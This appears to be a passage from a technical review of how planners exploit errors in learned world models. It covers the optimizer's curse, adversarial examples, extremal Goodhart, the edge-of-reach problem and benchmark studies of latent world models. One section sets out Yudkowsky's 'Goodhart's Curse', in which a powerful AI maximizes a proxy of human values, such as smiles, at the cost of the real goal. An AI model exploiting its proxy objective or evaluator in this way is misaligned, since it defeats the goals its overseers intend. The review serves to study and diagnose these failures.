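At $h = 11$ these are 11 and 10, so the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most 1. The model therefore cannot rate one policy more than 1 above another that is truly better by more than 1, because its errors on the two would have to add up to more than 2. By similar reasoning, Lobel and Parr bound the regret of the policy the model rates highest by twice the largest error. Here that bound is 2, out of a possible return of 11.

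With the tolerance still 1, a horizon of 101 steps requires a model error of 0.0001, so the error must be a hundred times smaller to plan ten times as far ahead. But a tolerance of 1 is much stricter when returns can reach 101. If the tolerance grows in proportion to the horizon, an error of 0.001 is enough.

Engineers would struggle to apply the formula to a robot. The error $\delta$ is the maximum over all states and actions, including those that nobody recorded, so they can't measure it from the data. It also doesn't depend on how far a wrong prediction is from the correct state. If a model divides positions into a fine grid and always predicts the cell next to the correct one, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only 2 steps.

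The guarantee is conservative in other ways. The paper compares several models of a three-state problem at $\gamma = 0.9$, using policies that take the first action with the same probability in every state. A model with an error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one with a smaller error of 0.64 had a reversal of 4.35. The formula's upper limits for these reversals are 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. The size of the largest reversal depended more on where the errors fell than on how large they were. Staying within the safe horizon protects only the ranking of returns at that horizon. If the task depends on later rewards, the first loss in Jiang and colleagues' bound still applies, and shortening plans can cause other failures.

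### What a horizon effect can show

Under all three explanations, planning further ahead can make a planner perform worse. A longer plan accumulates more noise, gives the search more numbers to adjust together, and has more time to reach states that the data don't cover. A drop in performance at long horizons therefore doesn't show which explanation applies.

*HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon of a planner using the cross-entropy method and left its trained models unchanged. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were between 9% and 86% lower than at the usual setting of 6. The paper attributes the drop to accumulating prediction error. But the planner also had to search over longer plans with the same number of samples, so it may have searched them less well.

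Disappointment doesn't always grow much with the horizon. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured disappointment of 2.05 to 2.19 across several planners at 10 steps, and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30. Most of it was already present at the shortest horizon, which the paper attributes to a value estimate that is optimistic by design. We can't infer regret from these figures.

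In some cases, planning fails over long horizons because of the cost function rather than the model. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. After the researchers replaced its cost function with a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, it reached 98% at both distances.

One-step accuracy, which the safe horizon depends on, can also be a poor guide to how well a model plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three models on a navigation task and found that the one with the worst one-step predictions was by far the best for long plans. According to the paper, this may be because a more accurate model pushed the planner toward extreme actions that the cost function didn't penalize until the end of the plan. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found that with a better cost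 function, the most accurate model also planned best.

Adding data of the same kind is a more informative test of what causes the decline than lengthening the horizon. If chance errors cause it, the best horizon should lengthen as the data grow, as it did for Jiang and colleagues. If the model is too simple, or the recordings don't include the states where plans fail, more of the same data should change little, as with the straight line fitted to the robot's pushes.

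## Cases that separate the three explanations

When a plan fails and a better one was available, the model must have rated the failed plan too highly. The three explanations are easy to conflate because chance errors, adversarial examples and extrapolation all produce overestimates, and the planner selects overestimates whatever their source.

### The argument that all three are one phenomenon

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Curse* is about a powerful AI system that optimizes an imperfect proxy for human values, but the reasoning applies equally to predicted and true return:

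1. A plan's predicted return is its true return plus an error, which may be positive or negative.
2. The planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted return. A plan can come out on top because it is good, because its error is large, or both.
3. The planner therefore tends to choose plans with large positive errors, although no part of it is looking for errors.
4. A stronger search considers more plans and finds larger errors. Gradient ascent never lists its options, but it still selects implicitly from all the plans it could have reached.

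It follows that stronger search leads to more disappointment, whatever caused the errors.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with ten actions. Five are worth \$10 each, and their estimates have normal noise with a standard deviation of \$2. The other five lose \$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. All ten estimates are unbiased, but one of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore loses about \$17 on average, while choosing at random would lose \$5 on average.

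Part of the argument holds without any assumptions about the errors. Regret is at most the disappointment plus the amount by which the model underrates the best plan. So whenever the planner chooses wrongly, the model overrates the chosen plan relative to the best one by at least the regret. A model that underrates every plan can still mislead the planner if it underrates the best plan most.

Yudkowsky also warns that a wide search can exploit flaws in a correction as easily as flaws in the original estimates. For example, an analyst who is certain that the true return follows a straight line will see no need to correct the line fitted to the robot's pushes, even at the force where the robot earns nothing.

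Every time a planner makes a wrong choice, its model has overestimated the chosen option relative to a better one, so this overestimate can't explain why a particular wrong choice happened. An engineer also can't use it to locate the model's errors or to judge whether more data of the same kind would reduce them.

The argument also leaves out how the search finds the errors. In the earlier example with plans of 50 numbers, scoring 9,000 plans with the cross-entropy method was equivalent to more than $10^{470}$ random draws. We could call $10^{470}$ the effective size of the search, but we only know that figure from working out how far the method moves along the error. A prediction based on the 9,000 plans scored would have been very different.

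More disappointment doesn't imply a lower true return. With equal normal noise, disappointment and true return both keep rising. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges this case and says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It offers one clue, an asymmetry between proxy and goal. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but producing as many smiles as possible could mean covering the world in microscopic smiley faces, with no happiness at all.

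The pushing example has the same asymmetry. The force that is actually best has a predicted return almost twice as high as that of any force in the data, but the force with the highest predicted return has a true return of zero. If predicted and true returns were jointly normal, choosing a force with a high value of either would also give a high value of the other on average.

Garrabrant first tried to divide Yudkowsky's single curse into separate mechanisms. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* proposed three, the first being regression to the mean, and he later replaced it with a classification that has four.

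### Four test cases

**Ten unrelated plans.** Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate is overvalued by 1.54 on average, and the optimizer's curse explains this case completely. A second model fitted to fresh data would value that plan correctly on average, and would rank it first only one time in ten. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data halves the average overestimate to 0.77. One plan's score gives no information about another's, so a planner that searches in rounds can't use earlier scores to decide which plans to try next.

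Extremal Goodhart explains the error when the planner raises the robot's push to 4, because the straight line was fitted only to pushes between 0 and 1. The optimizer's curse doesn't apply because there are no lucky estimates to select. Adversarial examples don't explain the error either, because the push is a single number and so there are no small changes to coordinate.

**Small coordinated changes within the usual range.** Suppose a plan of 50 numbers will fail, and its predicted return must rise by 1 for the model to predict success. As before, the model's error is the sum of the numbers divided by $\sqrt{50}$, and each number has a standard deviation of 1 across random plans. Raising every number by 0.2 raises the predicted return by $0.2\sqrt{50}$, or about 1.4, which flips the prediction without changing the true outcome. If each number instead moved up or down by 0.2 at random, the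 prediction would flip about once in ten million tries. The altered plan is about 1.4 from the original, while two random plans are typically about 10 apart.

The adversarial explanation fits best here because the direction of the change is what matters. Nearly every new plan of this length, including all those the model predicts correctly, is an exact combination of 50 numbers that nobody has recorded, so novelty alone does not make this plan a case of extremal Goodhart.

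**A systematic error where data is plentiful.** A delivery robot chooses between two corridors and has records of 10,000 trips along each. Trips take 100 seconds on average along corridor A and 110 along corridor B. The clock for corridor B started late, so every recorded time is 20 seconds too short. The model predicts 100 seconds for A and 90 for B, and the robot takes B. On average, the trip takes 20 seconds longer than predicted (the disappointment) and 10 seconds longer than a trip along A (the regret).

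None of the three explanations fits this case cleanly. If single trips vary by 30 seconds, the average over 10,000 of them is accurate to about 0.3 seconds, so chance hardly matters. The planner compared two options and followed no gradient. The data cover both corridors thoroughly. A second model of any form would agree with the first, and so would held-out records, because the training data and the held-out records contain the same fault. The wrong position records that Tian and colleagues found are an error of this kind.

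The optimizer's curse still formally applies if we treat the clock's fault as a single random draw. If the clock was equally likely to start 20 seconds late or 20 seconds early, the estimate for B was unbiased before anyone installed the clock. In one case the robot would take B and the trip would last 20 seconds longer than estimated. In the other it would correctly take A, so the expected underestimate is 10 seconds. This average might give an engineer a reason to distrust clocks before installing one, but it doesn't predict what will happen on the next trip, because the same clock will be wrong by the same amount.

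A systematic error may also do no harm. If the clocks in both corridors started 20 seconds late, the robot would still choose A. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), whose title states the general point, studied 45 policies on two tasks. Results got worse in a stress test but showed no systematic upward exploitation. Two tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

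### When the dynamics model is perfect

In all four cases the error is in the model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure that looks like model exploitation but persists when the model has no errors.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice. Model-based methods fit a dynamics model to the recordings, then train the policy on sequences the model generates. Each sequence, called a rollout, starts from a recorded state. Because prediction errors accumulate, rollouts usually stop after a few steps; Sims and colleagues used one or five in their method.

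A few steps give only a small part of the return, so a second learned function has to estimate the rest. This value function, $Q(s, a)$, estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s, a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would take there. The estimate for one state therefore depends on the estimate for the next. Meanwhile, training also adjusts the policy to choose actions with higher $Q$.

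Researchers had assumed that any failure of this procedure came from errors in the dynamics model. They penalized imagined steps where the model was uncertain, and often measured that uncertainty by how much several separately trained models disagreed. If the assumption were right, a perfect model would need no penalty and would give the best results.

#### What happened with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. This makes the uncertainty penalties zero, so methods that differ only in their penalties become identical. The table compares MOBILE, the leading method with such a penalty at the time, and RAVL, the alternative they propose. In the three tasks, a simulated robot has to run, hop or walk. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

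| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
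| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The paper describes this as complete failure, which is true of five of the nine data sets. On Halfcheetah, MOBILE lost about a fifth of its score on one data set and little or nothing on the other two. The paper gives identical scores and spreads for these two, which may be a copying error. On one Walker2d data set, the researchers also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO, an older method with an uncertainty penalty, failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned the penalty.

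This procedure is a diagnostic test. A perfect simulator has no model errors to exploit, so something else must have caused the collapse. Nobody would run the procedure in practice, because an engineer with a perfect simulator would have no reason to stop rollouts after a few steps.

#### Values that nobody checks

The cause is a set of states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach, that rollouts can reach only on their last step. Suppose a robot's recorded positions run from 0 to 10, it can move at most 1 unit per step, and rollouts last five steps. A position of 14.5 is then reachable only on the fifth step. The rollout ends there, so the robot never tries an action from that position, and the update never corrects the position's value. But the update still uses that value to estimate the value of the position before it.

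The network's value estimates at these states are arbitrary, and some are too high. The policy learns to reach the states with the highest estimates. An error of $\epsilon$ at the end of a $k$-step rollout contributes $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$, so the overestimate spreads backward. Because one network represents all the values, raising the estimates at nearby states can also raise the estimate at the end of the rollout, and the cycle repeats.

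On one Walker2d data set, estimated values rose above $10^{10}$. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size, so rewards in the model would have had to be about $10^8$ per step to produce such values. They averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On the other two data sets the researchers checked, rewards in the model were slightly lower than the true ones, so the high estimates came from the value function.

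They confirmed this in a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics, where rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to drift toward unvisited states, and collapsed after about 160 rounds. It succeeded when the researchers supplied correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up just 0.4% of the states that came up in training.

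#### The fix and later work

RAVL trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update:

$$Q^n(s, a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \min_i Q^i(s', \pi(s'))$$

The value functions tend to agree at states where training corrects them and to disagree at edge-of-reach states, where it does not, so taking their minimum lowers the estimate mainly at edge-of-reach states. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored at least 76 on all nine data sets. With learned models, it scored about as well as the leading methods.

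Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident, because models are also less certain far from the recorded states. They support this with a moderate correlation (0.27 to 0.49 across three data sets) between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions. The dynamics models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and the researchers accept that model errors matter elsewhere. In their tests with camera images, RAVL worked better with an uncertainty penalty than without one.

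The most direct follow-up is by Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Instead of lowering the value estimates, they use much longer rollouts. If $\delta_j$ is the largest error in the $j$-th value update along a rollout of $H$ steps, they bound the error at the starting state by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

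At a discount factor of 0.99, 95% of the error at the edge remains after a rollout of 5 steps, 53% after 64 steps and less than 1% after 512. The bound covers only error relative to the imagined world, so errors in the dynamics model add to it. To limit these, Ni and colleagues train 100 models and stop a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. Rollouts then often last between 64 and 512 steps.

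Over twelve data sets for the same three robots, this method averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best method that uses penalties or similar safeguards. When the researchers stopped rollouts at a stricter limit, which 10% of the recorded data would exceed, the average fell to 22.5 and the value estimates became far too high. This supports Sims and colleagues' account without relying on a perfect model. But model errors still mattered on some tasks, because adding an uncertainty penalty improved the results. On one Hopper data set, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

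Other work also questions keeping rollouts short. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) found that errors need not grow exponentially if the policy reacts to the simulated state, and that long rollouts can then improve value estimates. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) treats rollout length as a compromise between the value-function bias that builds up with short rollouts and the model error that builds up with long ones. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still attributes the poor performance of policies optimized in a learned model to inevitable model errors.

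Each of the three explanations describes part of the edge-of-reach failure. The policy selects overestimates, climbs toward them step by step, and finds them at states where training never corrected the value function. But none of the explanations includes feedback, because they all assume that the learned function stays fixed while the planner searches it. In this failure, each overestimate that the policy selects becomes training data for the next round of estimates.

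### Observations that would tell them apart

If a simulator is available, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics shows whether the planner depends on model errors at all. If it does, the most useful experiments change one thing at a time. The test for extremal Goodhart, for example, varies only how far plans can be from the data. To test whether the search follows the errors, an engineer can compare scoring the same number of plans in one batch and in many rounds.

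A second model is informative only if the engineer knows whether it differs from the first in its data or in its form.

The optimizer's-curse column in the table assumes normally distributed noise of equal size on every plan. A real failure often has several causes, so it may match different columns in different rows.

| Observation | Optimizer's curse | Adversarial examples | Extremal Goodhart | Systematic error within the data |
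|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of disappointment | Slow, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | Fast, often nearly in proportion to rounds or gradient steps, until plans reach a limit | Small near the data, then faster as plans move away | Stops once the planner has found the overrated plan |
| True return as search grows stronger | Keeps rising | Rises while real improvements remain, then may stall or fall | Rises, then falls once plans go too far | Falls if search uncovers an overrated bad plan; unaffected if the error is the same for all plans |
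| Location of chosen plans | Anywhere among the candidates | Often within the usual range of each action, but in an unusual combination | Far from the data, or past a change of regime | Among plans like those recorded |
| Agreement of a second model | With fresh data, it values the chosen plan correctly on average | It often shares the error, but may give the plan a lower score | It agrees if it extrapolates in the same way, and may disagree sharply if not | It agrees if its data have the same fault |
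| Same number of plans scored in many rounds instead of one batch | No difference if the plans are unrelated | Much larger errors, especially for plans with many numbers | Matters only if the rounds carry plans further from the data | Little difference once the planner has found the overrated plan |
| More data of the same kind | Disappointment shrinks | Chance errors shrink, but errors from misleading patterns in the data remain | Little change without data from the new region | No change until someone corrects the records |

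## Experiments in which planners search longer

A planner normally carries out only its final plan, so nobody learns whether an earlier one would have worked. Tian and colleagues recorded a planner's current plan after every round of search and ran each plan in a simulator.

The experiments used world models that other researchers had trained and released. An encoder network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The model takes the numbers for the current image and a block of five actions, and predicts the numbers for the image five actions later. The planner is given a picture of the goal. A plan's predicted cost is the distance between its predicted final state and the goal, and its true cost is the same distance measured from the image that the simulator actually reaches. A low cost corresponds to a high return.

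The planner was the cross-entropy method with its released settings. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 plans of 25 actions and kept 30 of them. Its current plan was the mean of its sampling distribution.

The decline was steepest with the DINO-WM model on Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door to reach its goal. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. Between rounds 11 and 30, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose. With a second model, LeWM, success fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

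### Plans that worked and then stopped working

Tian and colleagues took the problems that a planner's plan solved in at least one round and defined the planner's adversarial rate as the share of those problems that its final plan failed to solve. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The additional tasks are moving a jointed arm (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and steering through a maze (PointMaze). JEPA-WM is a third released model.

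| Task | Planner and model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
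| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the first seven planners need repair and the other six are sound. The planners on either side of the dividing line had 15 failures in 104 and 15 in 178, a difference that chance could easily produce. However, ten of the combinations fell into the same groups on a separate set of problems.

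The adversarial rate overstates the harm done by a longer search. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but never more than about 83 in the same round. Its final plans solved 58, which is 64 fewer than the 122 but only about 25 fewer than its best round. On Cube, the final plans solved about 9 fewer than the best round. Plans that switched between success and failure at random would also produce a high adversarial rate.

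Still, many of these failures meet the definition of model exploitation. Tian and colleagues could compare the predicted costs of the working and failing plans on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost in every case.

### Testing the explanations on the failed plans

Limiting each action to its recorded range did not eliminate planners' failures, so choosing actions larger than any in the recordings cannot be the only cause. On Wall, the limit cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range before the limit, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. On TwoRoom, the rate fell from 7% to 1%, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70, because the restricted planner found fewer working plans.

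Tian and colleagues also tested whether a score could identify failing plans among those the search had already selected for convincing predictions. On problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round, they measured how often a failing plan got a more suspicious score than a working one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For the predicted cost, the rate was 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. Scores based on the size of the actions reached 63% on Wall but no more than 56% on Cube.

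The model's ranking of candidates also deteriorates during a search. On Wall, the researchers executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and true costs. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. By round 20, it was only 44% as large.

This share corresponds to the factor $k$ from the optimizer's curse. If errors are unrelated to true cost, their variance rose from less than a fifth of the variance in true cost to about 1.3 times that variance. Some of this rise would occur in any search that narrows its candidates, since similar plans have similar true costs. But with a share of 44%, the candidate with the lower predicted cost would still be the better of two on average, so the falling success rate suggests that the share was much lower, or negative, on many of the problems.

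#### More candidates or more rounds

Tian and colleagues tried adding search rounds and adding candidates within each round. Extra rounds should do more damage, because an adaptive search can follow the model's errors from one round to the next.

| Search | Total candidates | Success on Wall | Success on Cube | Success on TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds of 300 | 9,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
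| 30 rounds of 900 | 27,000 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 60 rounds of 300 | 18,000 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

They caution that neither larger budget gave a significant gain over the standard one, so the rise to 0.45 may be chance. The gap between 0.45 and 0.28 is less likely to be chance, since it is about three standard errors if we treat the two results as independent samples of 148 problems. The search with more rounds scored fewer candidates but did worse, which a calculation based only on the number of candidates would not predict. The other two tasks don't show this pattern.

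### Wrong position records on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the recorded images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position. Its validation loss looked normal, but the failing plans exploited the error with actions that were too large.

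The researchers then fine-tuned the model on corrected positions.

| Model used on Wall | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.39 | 52% |
| Positions corrected with the simulator | 0.82 | 5% |
| Positions read from the images | 0.85 | 3% |

The improvement came from correcting the positions, not from the extra training. On 50 of the problems, the same fine-tuning reached 0.42 with the original positions and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

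The error on Wall is therefore mainly a systematic error within the data, like the late clock in the corridor example. It isn't the optimizer's curse in its simple form, because a fresh data set with the same fault would produce the same error. Extremal Goodhart explains part of the damage, since some of the oversized actions lay outside the recorded range. But restricting the range removed only 15 points of the adversarial rate, while correcting the positions removed 47. The adversarial account describes how the planner reached the error. The model was wrong from the start, but success peaked at round 11 and fell as further rounds pushed the plans toward lower predicted cost.

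The faulty positions on Wall can't explain the failures on Cube or Reacher. On Cube, nearly all the actions were ordinary and the predicted final states looked familiar, which fits an unusual combination of ordinary actions better than a move to extreme values. Nobody has traced those errors to a source, so faulty records could also be the cause there.

Making a model more accurate did not always lower its adversarial rate. On TwoRoom, recalculating some of LeWM's internal averages reduced its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but its adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

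### Checking a plan against its own prediction

A plan can be checked for consistency because it specifies actions as well as predicted states, whereas an image made to fool a classifier contains nothing to check the classifier's answer against. If the plan's actions include a large movement to the right but its predicted states show a small one, the two disagree. Tian and colleagues use this comparison in what they call the round-trip check.

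They train a small network $g$ on the recordings to look at two consecutive encoded states and estimate the actions that led from one to the other. It can't recover the five individual actions in a block, because many sequences lead to the same place. Two steps right followed by three pauses end where three pauses followed by two steps right do. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average, while one that estimated their sum explained 96% of its variation. The check therefore compares only sums:

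$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the predicted state before block $t$, $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in that block and $H$ is the number of blocks. The world model is unchanged, but the planner adds $r(a)$ to each plan's predicted cost, with a weight that keeps the two on a similar scale. This raises the cost of plans whose actions don't match their predicted effects, so the search moves to other plans.

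| Method, without replanning | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, stopped at a round chosen on separate problems | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| CEM, stopped at its best round on the test problems | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with a check on individual actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Early stopping avoids the decline but can't find plans the search never reached. With the check, CEM's adversarial rate on Wall fell to 10%. The check also raised the share of a predicted cost difference between candidates that was real at round 20, from 44% to 80%.

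On Wall, the researchers also penalized plans on which the released model and four that they retrained disagreed. Success reached 0.61, well above 0.39 but below 0.76. The models therefore differed on some of the bad plans, even though faulty position records caused most of the failures.

The check raised the success rates of all seven planners whose adversarial rates were above the dividing line, five of them significantly. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 0.56 to 0.94. Planners with low adversarial rates mostly got worse, with success falling from 0.67 to 0.52 for JEPA-WM on PushT and from 1.00 to 0.92 for DINO-WM on PointMaze. An engineer would need to measure the adversarial rate before using the check, which means executing plans in a simulator or on the real system.

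### What replanning hides

Most published benchmarks let the planner replan as it goes. On Wall, the released procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before success starts to fall. With this setup, CEM solved 0.88 of the problems by its second plan, and the round-trip check raised this only to 0.89. The check helped the first plan more, raising its success rate from 0.54 to 0.66. Reporting only the 0.88 would hide the fact that a 30-round search fails on most problems.

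Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found that replanning can also hide the effect of a weak search. With JEPA-WM on PointMaze, searching 5 rounds of 64 plans without replanning succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 77% for 30 rounds of 300. With replanning, the success rates were 90% and 91%.

Replanning can also make exploitation worse, as Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. Planners often start each search from the previous solution to save time, so the same plan goes through many more optimization steps than a single search runs.

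### Earlier evidence from a reactor and simulated robots

Boney and colleagues described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. In one example, they trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor's operation, then used 10,000 gradient steps to plan 30 hours of settings for the reactor's three valves. The plan changed the valves abruptly, the reactor departed from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its limit. The search had 900 numbers to adjust, one for each of the three valves at 300 points in time, although Boney and colleagues call the problem low-dimensional.

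They also compared two simulated robots. On a cart balancing a pole, which needs one number per action, neither gradient search nor CEM exploited the model noticeably. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six numbers per action, gradient search found plans whose predicted rewards were much higher than their true rewards, and CEM did too, but less so. This agrees with the argument that more dimensions and a more directed search produce larger errors. But the cart's model was already very accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions.

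"Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders" keeps plans close to past experience by using a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove added noise from recorded trajectories. The network changes familiar trajectories little and unfamiliar ones a lot, so the planner's objective includes a penalty proportional to the size of the change. On Half-cheetah with replanning, gradient search failed completely without the penalty and earned an average return of 12,796 with it. The penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method (CEM) from 10,955 to 12,967, although returns varied by about 3,000 around these averages. Extreme plans and plans that combine ordinary actions badly can both be unfamiliar, so these results don't show which kind caused the failures. The penalty also discouraged exploration. Robots that learned from scratch with it improved quickly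 but stopped improving after about 10 episodes.

Lutter and colleagues, whose humanoid plans had the figure floating in midair, compared the rewards planners predicted with the rewards they obtained. Planners rarely overestimated their rewards when they used the true dynamics, but often did when they used learned models. On the humanoid, planners with learned models overestimated at almost every time step. On the other bodies, the most common difference between predicted and obtained rewards was zero.

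The ball that passed through the cup is better evidence about the effect of search than the floating humanoid. The humanoid models made obviously wrong predictions even for action sequences that no planner had optimized, so the planner didn't need to search hard to find an error. In the cup task, the model correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup under ordinary action sequences, and only the planner found sequences where it predicted the ball would pass through. Lutter and colleagues ran a single CEM round each time they replanned, so their experiments don't show whether more rounds would have made the exploitation worse.

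### Gradient planners

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested longer gradient searches on AntMaze, a task in which a simulated robot moves through a maze. They paused at 720 points, fixed the next subgoal, and executed the plans that the search had reached after different numbers of gradient steps.

| Gradient steps | Distance from the subgoal after execution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
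| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

Nearly all the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, but the predicted distance kept shrinking. The gap between the predicted and true distances nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7. The plans stopped improving but did not get much worse, as one would expect if the search had no improvement left to find and the model's error kept growing.

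Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model was equally bad at judging plans from other sources. They executed eight plans from each source at each of 300 points and checked whether the model picked the best of the eight. A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | How often the model picked the best | Average overestimate | True distance after the model's pick |
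|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The same model ranked recorded and proposed plans usefully but ranked the plans its own search produced no better than chance. This is partly because the winning plans from eight long searches tend to be about equally good and so are hard to rank. That similarity can't explain the large average overestimate. The recorded plans also show that accurate ranking isn't enough, because even the ones the model picked ended far from the subgoal.

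In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) changed only the number of gradient-based updates at one decision on PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials. All the changes happened in a single scene, so this is weak evidence of a general decline.

### When more search helps

Several studies from 2026 found that a larger search helped or made little difference. Zhang and Li compared searches of 5 rounds of 64 plans with searches of 30 rounds of 300, using two models on three tasks. The success rate with a single plan rose in all six cases, including from 12.5% to 67.4% with JEPA-WM on PushT and from 16.0% to 64.6% with DINO-WM on Wall.

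The Wall result seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who got 39% with a model of the same name and the same search budget. But Zhang and Li used a version of DINO-WM trained for the later JEPA-WM release, and somewhat longer plans. They also tested only two budgets, so success could have peaked between them and still ended well above where it started.

After the larger search, the plan that the model rated best did about as well as a random plan from the final round (75.7% versus 76.9% on PointMaze with JEPA-WM). By then the search had moved all its candidates into the same region, so which one was picked hardly mattered.

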